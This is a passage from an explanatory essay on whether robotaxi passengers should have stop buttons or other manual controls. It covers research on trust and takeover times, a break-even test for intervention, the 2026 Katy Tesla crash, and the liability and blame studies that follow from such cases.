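Experience with the controls can also make people more comfortable. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reports interviews with Tesla users. One driver intervened whenever the car felt unsafe but still grew more comfortable the more they drove, and credited this to feeling less tired. Less fatigue explains why someone would enjoy the system, but it isn't evidence that the system had become safer.

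An override can also stop people from learning that a car is competent. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, built a mathematical model of trust from the answers of 100 people who watched driving videos. It is based on the idea that trust rises when someone leaves an incident to the car and sees it succeed, and falls when they see it fail. A nervous driver who takes over at every pedestrian never finds out whether the car would have stopped. Stop requests have the same drawback, because a passenger who ends the ride before the car reaches traffic cones will not see it steer around them.

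### Public opinion after fatal crashes

Most people have never seen a driverless car make a mistake, but they have heard about the deaths because fatal crashes make the news. They don't hear about the miles driven without incident, so they are in much the same position as the participants who saw only the model's errors.

Surveys by AAA, an American motoring organization, suggest that the crashes of March 2018 made drivers more afraid of self-driving cars. In early 2017, 78 percent of American drivers told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. By the end of that year, the figure had fallen to 63 percent. In April 2018, a few weeks after Elaine Herzberg and Walter Huang died, it was back up to 73 percent.

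Chance would rarely produce a 10-point change in surveys of about 1,000 people. The surveys can't separate the effects of the two deaths, and many respondents probably didn't distinguish between Uber's test car and Huang's Tesla.

In 2025, about six in ten drivers told AAA they were still afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13 percent said they would trust one enough to do so. Fear was close to its level before Herzberg's death, so the crashes may have delayed a decline in fear without causing a lasting increase.

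People can also fear self-driving cars while believing they are safer. Oetermann and colleagues cite a representative German survey from 2018 in which 60 percent of respondents expected self-driving cars to increase safety and 89 percent had reservations about them, so at least 49 percent held both views. Better crash statistics may do little to reassure these people, since they already expect the cars to be safer.

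National surveys mostly reach people who have never ridden in a robotaxi. Riders probably trust the cars more, but comparing them with non-riders would exaggerate the effect of riding, because people who already trust robotaxis are more likely to book one. To measure that effect, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a first ride, and include those who refused a second.

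### How safe people demand the cars to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied how safe self-driving cars would have to be before people switched to them. Across three experiments with 4,566 participants, people demanded extremely high levels of safety, perhaps higher than engineers can achieve. The researchers attributed this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to the "better-than-average effect", people's tendency to think that they drive better than most others, and found both biases hard to correct.

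The better-than-average effect can keep a safer car off the road. Suppose every driver in a city believes she has half the average crash risk. A car with 40 percent fewer crashes than average seems more dangerous to her than her own driving, so she refuses it. If everyone refuses, the city misses a 40 percent reduction in crashes. But some of these drivers are right about their own risk, and they aren't biased when they demand a car that is safer than their own driving.

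An override appeals to passengers who believe they drive better than the car, because it lets them take over. But a robotaxi passenger would not be driving if she took an ordinary taxi instead, so she should compare the robotaxi with the taxi driver rather than with herself.

### Overtrust

The opposite danger is relying on a car more than its performance warrants, as the inattentive drivers in the fatal Tesla crashes apparently did. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* surveyed users of these cars, who reported high trust and said they monitored the car most of the time. Only 1 percent admitted to rarely watching the road, and 1 percent admitted to sleeping. People tend to underreport behavior they know is dangerous, so the true shares are probably higher.

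Even people whose feelings about a car are accurate may not rely on it sensibly. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, in which 42 university students watched simulated driving videos in three sessions. Each session began with ten videos. The car handled all ten safely for half the students, which encouraged overtrust, and failed in all ten for the rest, which encouraged undertrust. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session.

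Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they wanted to take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did, and then rated their trust. In both groups, the ratings soon matched how often the car was failing, but decisions about taking over still depended on whether the first ten videos had shown successes or failures. With a questionnaire alone, researchers would have missed that the students had only partly adjusted to the car's real performance.

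Ayoub and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers took a first trip with no requests to take over. Their trust did not fall when the car asked them to take over on a second trip. A robotaxi passenger who has had 100 smooth rides may be similarly slow to take the first warning sign seriously.

A stop button could add to overtrust. A passenger may accept a ride she would otherwise refuse because she thinks she can always end it, without realizing that the button won't help her when traffic cones are 30 meters ahead. The forecasting experiments suggest that people respond to weak controls almost as much as to strong ones. If so, a company could win passengers' trust with a button that does very little.

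The button would also reassure passengers equally however well the car drives. On city streets, where Waymo's injury record is much better than that of human drivers, this would bring nervous people's behavior closer to what the evidence supports. But it would also encourage them to ride on a freeway in a car whose software cannot reliably recognize a closed lane, a risk they had been right to avoid.

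### Testing whether passengers press stop when they should

Researchers could learn more by comparing passengers' decisions with the car's actual mistakes. Ayoub and colleagues did this with an "agreement fraction", the share of videos in which a student's first decision fitted what the car then did. A decision fitted if the student left the car alone when it was about to succeed or took over when it was about to fail.

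This measure has a weakness when failures are rare, because someone who never intervenes gets a high score. Applied to a stop button and 20 videos with one failure, it would rank three imaginary passengers like this:

| Passenger | Presses stop in the one dangerous video | Presses stop in the 19 safe videos | Agreement fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | No | 0 | 95% |
| Presses when something looks wrong | Yes | 2 | 90% |
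| Always presses | Yes | 19 | 5% |

The passenger who never presses stop gets the best score despite having the only crash. A better test would report two rates: the share of dangerous situations in which passengers press stop in time, and the share of safe situations in which they press it. If the two rates are equal, passengers can't tell dangerous situations from safe ones.

Researchers could test how the button affects trust by randomly giving some passengers a working button and others none, in simulated cars that drive well or badly. If the button made people equally willing to ride in both cars, it would be making them trust the bad car too much. The simulation would have to run without pausing, unlike the videos in Ayoub's experiment, which paused for nine seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 120 meters.

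Some of the tests should involve groups, because one passenger's request to stop ends the ride for everyone. *When Three Share the Ride* used virtual reality to study trust among 36 people riding in threes. A similar experiment could show whether companions talk a worried passenger out of pressing stop, or notice a danger she has missed.

Simulators have to show failures far more often than they occur on the road, which probably keeps people unusually alert. Robotaxi companies could check the simulator results against real rides. About 96 dangerous situations would be enough to estimate how often passengers press stop, to within 10 percentage points. If a dangerous mistake happened on one ride in 10,000, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would produce 96 of them in less than three weeks. Independent reviewers would have to find these moments in the cars' recordings, including those when nobody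 pressed stop.

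## Whether human intervention prevents more harm than it causes

A passenger who presses stop in most dangerous situations can still make a robotaxi more dangerous overall if her needless stops cause more harm than her useful ones prevent. The same is true if she has a brake pedal, a steering wheel or any other control.

### A break-even test

On safety grounds, a control is worth having if

*d* × *s* × *H* > *u* × *c*

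The left side is the harm that the control prevents, where *d* is the rate of dangerous failures that a passenger could notice, *s* is the chance that acting helps, and *H* is the harm avoided when it does. The chance *s* is lower when passengers are asleep or react too late. The right side is the harm that the control causes, where *u* is the rate of needless uses and *c* is the average harm of each.

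Suppose passengers notice 0.5 dangerous failures per million miles and prevent a serious crash by acting in 30 percent of them. If a serious crash counts as 1 unit of harm, the control prevents 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15 units per million miles. If passengers also use it needlessly 20 times per million miles, it causes as much harm as it prevents when *c*, the average harm per needless use, is 0.15 ÷ 20 = 0.0075, or about one serious crash per 133 needless uses.

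| Control | Harm of each needless use (*c*) | Harm prevented per million miles | Harm caused per million miles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Passes |
| Grabbed steering wheel | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 | Fails |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much each term matters. Even with a perfect passenger (*s* = 1), the steering wheel would prevent 0.5 units of harm and cause 1. It would prevent more harm than it causes only if passengers grabbed it needlessly fewer than ten times per million miles.

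The gentle stop passes narrowly. A car that takes 22 meters to stop from 30 mph will often stop too late, so *s* is probably lower for a stop request than for hard braking. If *s* fell below 0.2, the gentle stop would fail too.

Better software also makes every control harder to justify. If *d* halves and passengers are frightened just as often, the break-even value of *c* halves to 0.00375, and the gentle stop causes more crashes than it prevents. A control that reduces crashes in a new fleet could therefore increase them in a mature one, unless designers also make each use safer.

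The test covers only crashes. A gentle stop also lets passengers leave a ride they no longer want, so it could be worth keeping even if it narrowly failed the test.

Researchers have measured some of the quantities in this test, mostly in studies of drivers. Crash statistics give a reasonable idea of *H*. Takeover experiments provide evidence on *s*, and a 2020 Waymo simulation on *d* and *s* together. There is much less evidence here on *u* and *c*, and none of these studies observed passengers in a robotaxi.

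### How quickly people take over

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or the start of a visible hazard. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

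At 30 mph, a car travels about 36 meters in 2.72 seconds, so a passenger who reacted as fast as the average participant would be too late if she looked up 30 meters from the cones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which isolates the effect of each one:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
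| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert and without a task | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something else with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| A warning, instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Warning by sound or vibration, instead of only by sight | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Still, the typical robotaxi passenger belongs to several of the groups that are slow to take over. She may be holding a phone and has probably never taken over from a car before. She also won't get a warning about the cones if the software has missed them.

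People responded faster in more urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds in highly urgent ones and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, so some of the slowest times probably come from people who saw no need to hurry.

Nearly all of these experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. The 2.72 seconds is also an average of averages. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers. A city with thousands of robotaxis has to plan for those outliers as well as the average passenger.

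*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a newer systematic review, found no agreement on a single takeover time that applies to every situation. It reports an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in data from four vehicle manufacturers, with averages for individual manufacturers ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

### Taking over quickly and taking over well

The meta-analysis measured how quickly people acted, but a driver can act quickly and still steer into the van. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. At 30 mph, the car would travel about 94 meters in that time.

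Some people take control before they look at the road. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?*, participants worked on another task until the car signaled them to take over. Depending on the scenario, between 17.9 and 25.6 percent pressed the takeover key before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither they nor the system was monitoring it. When the car had first prompted them to monitor the road, fewer than 2.6 percent pressed the key before looking. A stop request avoids this problem because the software keeps monitoring traffic after the passenger presses the button.

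Seeing the danger doesn't guarantee a good takeover either. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews experiments in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings did not reliably take over faster or better. Spare mental capacity and mental load seemed to matter more, and in one experiment stress made takeovers worse. A passenger might therefore know exactly where the worker and the van are and still steer badly because she is frightened.

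Experiments that give everyone one fixed task may also poorly represent back-seat passengers, who switch between using a phone, talking and looking out of the window. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people in a simulator and found that the variety of tasks and frequent switching between them affected how people took over driving.

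### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines takeovers from Level 2 systems on ordinary trips. Its data set has 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers, with matching records of speed, steering and pedal use. The study excludes planned maneuvers, such as turns and stops at red lights, and analyzes 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another vehicle.

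The researchers measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 meters behind another and closing at 5 meters per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than it had in the five seconds before.

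This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. People tend to step in while a situation is deteriorating, and braking takes time to reverse it. In the example above, the time to collision starts to rise only once the driver is slowing down 1.25 meters per second squared harder than the vehicle ahead. That threshold is the closing speed squared, divided by the gap. If the gap were closing at 10 meters per second, the threshold would be 5 meters per second squared, which is hard braking. When drivers braked as they took over, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about three-quarters of the 2,031 cases, the gap stopped closing or the time to collision recovered within five seconds.

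Drivers also seem to have been responding to how the car drove. Wang and Zhou built a model of human braking and found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human would. Accounting for this only slightly improved predictions of takeovers, but the link is some evidence that these takeovers weren't random.

The recordings can't show what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone, so we can't use them to tell useful takeovers from needless ones. The drivers were also supervising the car from behind the wheel, and many had already begun to brake or steer when the system switched off. A passenger reading a book would not yet have begun to respond.

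Needless interventions are also difficult to measure in a laboratory. In the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, students had to say in every video whether they wanted to take over. Robotaxi passengers aren't asked that every half-minute, so the share of students who said yes unnecessarily can't be converted into a rate per million miles. Students may also have guessed from the weather that the car would fail, because the researchers added fog or snow to the videos in which it failed but to only three of those in which it succeeded.

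### Waymo's simulation of what safety drivers prevented

Waymo tried to measure the benefit of intervention directly in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The study covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers at the wheel, and a much smaller number of driverless miles.

When a safety driver took over, Waymo could not observe what would have happened if its software had kept driving, so it simulated the next few seconds from the recorded scene. If the simulated car touched another vehicle, a person or an object, Waymo counted it as a contact that the safety driver had prevented.

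Waymo counted 47 contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and 29 happened only in simulation because a safety driver had taken over. According to the simulation, the drivers therefore prevented nearly five contacts per million miles. That is an estimate of *d* × *s* in the break-even test, but it can't directly replace the invented figure of 0.15 because it includes minor contacts, for which *H* is far below 1.

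This is good evidence that humans can catch the software's mistakes under the right conditions. But Waymo's safety drivers were trained employees who sat at the controls and whose job was to watch the road and be ready to act. A robotaxi passenger has none of these advantages. Even a paid supervisor can stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, so Waymo's result depends on its drivers having stayed alert.

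The simulation also estimates only the contacts that intervention prevented, not the harm from unnecessary takeovers. Waymo had to make assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and it was judging its own product. Waymo has changed the software many times since the 2019 version used in the simulation, so the study is now more useful as a method than as an estimate of how often today's cars need help.

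### The crash in Katy, Texas

Human intervention can also make a car deadly. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, a suburb of Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, a 44-year-old man who was alone in the car, had minor injuries.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Data from the car show that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at an intersection where drivers had to turn, but the car went straight, left the road and hit a house. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light.

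Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* gives more detail from the criminal complaint against the driver. Investigators allege that he was delivering food and had switched on Full Self-Driving after a drop-off. They also allege that he pressed the accelerator at one stop sign and the car continued through the intersection. No court has tested these allegations yet.

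Soon afterwards, the system signaled a left turn toward the next delivery and began to steer into it. The driver pressed the accelerator again. As he pressed harder, the steering wheel straightened and the car headed for the houses at the end of the street. According to the complaint, he held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describes the records slightly differently, reporting that the pedal reached 100 percent within six seconds.

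The car reached about 73 mph, hit a curb and left the ground before it struck the house. At that speed it had about six times the energy it would have had at the speed limit. The driver did not touch the brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or badly placed floor mat.

The driver first told police that the car was driving itself. He said the last thing he remembered was using Full Self-Driving on a highway earlier in the trip. He later told medical staff that he had been changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and that he had "passed out".

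Hospital tests on the driver found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. Investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid". They take these as evidence that he overrode the system on purpose because he wanted it to drive faster.

### What investigators still don't know

The most important open question is why he pressed the pedal. He may have wanted to go faster, as investigators allege, or he may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake and pushed harder when the car didn't slow down. He may also have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, and a hospital might not find any sign of a brief faint. Tesla's head of AI said the accelerator was still down after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), but that could fit any of the three explanations.

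It is also unclear why the car straightened out of its turn. An investigator wrote in the complaint that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed but leaves the steering to the system. If that is right, the system may have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast to make it. Alternatively, the driver may have turned the wheel himself. The answer would show whether he overrode both the steering and the speed, or only the speed while the software steered toward the end of the street.

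Avila's family disputes Tesla's version of events. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026), they allege in a lawsuit that the car either failed to recognize the end of the street or accelerated on its own. The pedal data are strong evidence against the claim that the car accelerated on its own, though the family's lawyers want to analyze the data themselves. The car could have failed to recognize the end of the street even if the driver set the speed.

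Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) goes slightly further than the evidence supports. The data are strong evidence that the driver commanded the speed, but they don't settle whether the car should have allowed it. Software that has a car's position and the local speed limit could prevent the car from doing 73 mph on a street that ends in 100 meters. A strict limit has its own risks, because a driver may sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger, but that would rarely require six seconds at full power toward a house. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is running its own investigation.

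### Why Katy matters more for accelerators than for stop buttons

Pressing the accelerator adds energy to the car, and in Katy it also overrode the system. In Key Largo, George McGee's foot on the accelerator likewise kept Autopilot from slowing the car. In both cases, pressing the pedal ended the software's control of the speed, but nobody who was looking at the road took over the driving.

A stop button can only slow or stop the car. If the Katy driver had slumped onto one, or pressed it in anger because the car was too timid, the car would have pulled over, no matter how hard or how long he pressed. That might have annoyed him or held up traffic, and on a fast road it could have caused a crash, but it could not have driven him into a house at 73 mph.

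A brake pedal without an accelerator falls in between. With only one pedal, nobody could press the wrong one. A hard stop in traffic can still hurt people, so the pedal would need a much lower value of *c* than a steering wheel to pass the break-even test. Engineers could also limit the speed an accelerator allows. A European rule lets a person move a stranded driverless car at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, the car has nearly 400 times less kinetic energy than the Tesla had in Katy.

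In the Katy crash, *c* was at least 1, but nobody can calculate the average harm of an accelerator override without knowing how many presses there were. Tesla drivers press the pedal whenever they want to go a little faster, and most of those presses presumably end without harm. The crash also involved a driver in a supervised car, where the pedals have to be within reach. It still supports NHTSA's worry that passengers could misuse manual controls, on purpose or by accident, since either could explain what the driver did.

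Intervention can also fail without adding to the harm, as it did in Anhui, where the warning came too late. Such a case lowers *s* without raising *u* or *c*, and it is a better reason to give earlier warnings than to weaken the control.

### What robotaxi companies could publish

Robotaxi companies are in a good position to supply the missing figures, because their cars record both what the passenger pressed and what was happening on the road. The most useful figure to publish would be the number of stop requests per million miles with a passenger aboard, broken down by type of road and type of control. It should exclude requests from passengers who had arrived or changed their plans, which companies could identify by asking passengers afterwards why they stopped the car.

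For each remaining request, the company could use Waymo's 2020 method, with a passenger in place of the safety driver. It would simulate the next minute as though nobody had pressed the button. The request was useful if the simulated car crashed or drove into a closed lane, but if the car drove on safely, the request was needless and belongs in *u*.

A count of useful requests isn't enough to calculate *s*, because it leaves out passengers who did nothing. Companies would also have to find the dangerous failures in which nobody pressed stop. Waymo could start with the seven freeway construction-zone incidents it recorded in the Bay Area in one day. For each one, it could report whether anyone was aboard, when the closure became visible from the back seat, whether the passenger asked to stop, and what the car did next.

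To estimate *c*, a company would need to record, for each needless stop, where the car came to rest, how hard the vehicles behind it braked, whether anything hit it, and whether the passenger got out beside moving traffic. Data on near misses would be especially useful, since serious crashes after a stop request should be rare.

Waymo has probably driven enough miles to distinguish a *c* of 0.005 from the break-even value of 0.0075. If passengers had been aboard for all of its 271 million driverless miles, the invented rates would give about 136 dangerous failures and 5,400 needless stops. Those stops would lead to about 27 serious crashes if *c* were 0.005 and about 41 if it were 0.0075. Chance alone would usually change the lower figure by no more than about 10. Empty trips would reduce these numbers, and software updates would make the older miles less relevant.

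Companies should publish *u* and *s* together. A company could improve *u* by hiding the button three menus deep, which would reduce needless stops. But frightened passengers would then take longer to find the button, and that harm would show up only in *s*.

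## Who is held responsible when control is shared

A passenger with a stop button may worry about being blamed if she presses it and causes a crash, or if she doesn't and someone dies. Most legal cases so far concern people who sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors have charged one of them for failing to intervene and another for intervening.

### The prosecutions in Tempe and Katy

Uber's operator in Tempe failed to intervene. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Uber had settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash, on undisclosed terms.

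NTSB investigators had named Uber's own failures among the causes of the crash, but prosecutors have to prove a specific crime beyond reasonable doubt. That is much easier against one operator who was using a phone than against a company whose employees shared the decisions to limit braking and reduce the crew.

In Katy, the driver is being held responsible for using his override. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, 2026, and he faces two to 20 years in prison if convicted. According to Covering Katy News, the investigator concluded that he recklessly caused Martha Avila's death by overriding the system, speeding, failing to brake and leaving the road. In Texas, recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so the case depends on why he pressed the accelerator. If he mistook it for the brake, he probably didn't knowingly take the risk.

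Avila's family is suing both the driver and Tesla for negligence, and accuses Tesla of defective design and of overstating what its software can do, FOX 26 Houston reports. The family suggests the car may have accelerated on its own, which would conflict with the criminal charge because the driver would not have chosen the speed. But a jury could also find that he chose the speed and that Tesla should have built a car that would not go 73 mph toward a house.

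### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found George McGee 67 percent responsible for the crash that killed Naibel Benavides, and Tesla 33 percent responsible. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with her family and with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' main criticisms of Autopilot's design were that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make them pay attention. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what it could do.

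Tesla owes only its share of the compensation, but all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* gives the amounts Tesla owes, and dividing the compensation by 0.33 gives the approximate totals:

| | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
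| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It pointed to his foot on the accelerator and to his admission that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that carmakers will stop adding safety features if juries punish them when reckless drivers override those features.

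McGee's admission shows that the crash would not have happened without his inattention, but Autopilot's design could also have been a necessary cause. If a better system had locked him out of Autopilot after repeated lapses, he might have been watching the road that night. The plaintiffs had to show that a different design would probably have changed what he did, and Tesla says their experts only speculated about this. On appeal, the plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

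In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. On November 9, Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw it out, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

Tesla could also get the damages reduced. It told the trial court that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. It also cited the case over Jeremy Banner's death, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025 on what Tesla calls a nearly identical record. If the Eleventh Circuit agreed, Tesla would owe only the $43 million in compensation.

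### Cases that no jury decided

Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits in the six months after the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, which cites the news site Electrek. News broke in June 2026 that Tesla had also settled with the daughter of Johna Story, the pedestrian killed in Arizona. She had sued both Tesla and the driver, and the terms are secret (Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026)). By early September, Tesla had settled another suit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026).

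A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so a settlement doesn't establish fault. The Arizona case would have been a useful test of what a jury expects from a driver whose car gives no warning. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA has said that in several crashes in poor visibility, Tesla's system either didn't detect the problem or alerted the driver too late to react. However, drivers can usually see sun glare without a warning.

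### Whom people blame when both make a mistake

Jurors may be inclined to blame the human before they hear the evidence. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested this in five studies, in which a total of 3,932 participants read about an imaginary crash that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary one. Either could be a human or a machine.

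In "bad intervention" cases, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the secondary driver. In the first study, they rated the secondary driver about 64 points higher than the primary driver on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility, with no reliable difference between humans and machines.

In "missed intervention" cases, the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Both had made a mistake, but participants blamed the human more. The machine and its maker received less blame when a human shared control:

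| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Blame on machine side, study 1 | Blame on machine side, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | Not tested | 75.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | Not tested |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The amount of extra blame people placed on the human varied a lot. It was about 17 points in the first two studies, but only 3.6 in the third, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. It was 10.7 in the fourth and just 2.6 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants. The evidence that the human gets extra blame is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

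Awad and colleagues conclude that if courts are left to set safety standards for these cars, juries may be too lenient on faulty software, and that federal rules may work better. The Benavides verdict is weak evidence of such bias. The jury assigned the larger share of responsibility to the driver, McGee, but he had taken his eyes off the road while pressing the accelerator.

The second study is the most worrying for robotaxis. A machine driving alone got a blame score of 75.6, and adding a human who could have intervened cut that score by about a fifth. If people think of a passenger with a stop button as a secondary driver, a company could avoid some blame by installing the button, even if it made the car no safer. The effect might be smaller for passengers, since the humans in these stories were there to monitor the car.

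### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who are blamed for failures they had little control over. Just as part of a car collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, these people take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane. Public discussion focused heavily on the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling such a situation.

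The Tempe case partly fits this idea. The operator was the only person convicted, although Uber had designed the braking delay and left her to supervise the car alone. But she had a real chance to prevent the death and was looking at her phone. She deserved some of the blame, and the better complaint is that nobody else at Uber shared the criminal consequences.

The Katy crash is a poor example of a driver being blamed for a crash he had little control over if he pressed the accelerator on purpose, because he then had full control of the speed. It would be a much better example if he had fainted. Blaming the driver in Anhui, who responded within about a second of a warning that came too late, would also be a much better example.

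The Benavides jury did not put all the blame on the driver, but blaming the driver has worked for Tesla elsewhere. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

Whether the company pays also depends on who is hurt. Benavides was a bystander, so her family could collect Tesla's 33 percent share. In most American states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault for his own injuries would collect nothing from the company, as Marquette University Law School points out.

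### Can a passenger have a duty to intervene?

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the German philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin worried that manufacturers who had to pay for every crash might delay cars that would save lives. One way to reduce that burden is to give the user a duty to watch the road and intervene, and to hold her liable if she fails.

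They argue that such a duty is fair only if the user has a real chance to prevent the crash. If she can't be expected to notice the danger in time, blaming her for the death is a kind of defamation, because it accuses her of killing someone through inattention when attention would not have helped. Like Sparrow and Howard, they point out that such a duty would make the car useless to many passengers.

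This argument rules out a general duty to intervene for robotaxi passengers, who have no reason to be watching the road. The duty also becomes less fair as the software improves, because dangerous moments become rarer and harder to anticipate.

Suppose a passenger sees a worker behind traffic cones from 150 meters away, realizes that the car hasn't slowed, and goes back to her phone. She had a real chance to act, and most people would think she behaved badly, but moral fault doesn't always create legal liability. English and American law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, while Germany and France can punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If the duty applied only to passengers who noticed a danger, they could avoid liability by never looking up, and courts would struggle to determine what a passenger had seen.

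Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that users could pay for crashes without taking the blame for them. They reject charging the individual whose car crashes, because only bad luck separates her from everyone else who took the same risk. Instead, all users would share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. A robotaxi company could similarly include a few cents of insurance in every fare.

### The United Kingdom's rules

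The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly distinguishes people who can fairly be expected to take over from people who can't. The government expects to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

A "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to control a car while it drives itself using a feature approved for use with such a person. She doesn't have to watch the road, but she must be fit to drive and respond when the car signals her to take over. Other cars will have features approved for use without a user-in-charge, and everyone in those cars is a passenger.

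| | User-in-charge | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Must be fit to drive | Yes | No |
| Must take over when the car asks | Yes | No |
| Criminally liable for how the car drives itself | No, unless she fails to take over in the time allowed | No |
| Who answers for the driving | The company that obtained approval for the car | That company and a licensed operator |

The user-in-charge needs explicit immunity because she sits where a driver sits, and a court might otherwise treat her as one. A passenger needs less protection, since driving offenses apply to people who drive. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is still responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance. If she takes the wheel, she becomes the driver and is responsible for how she drives.

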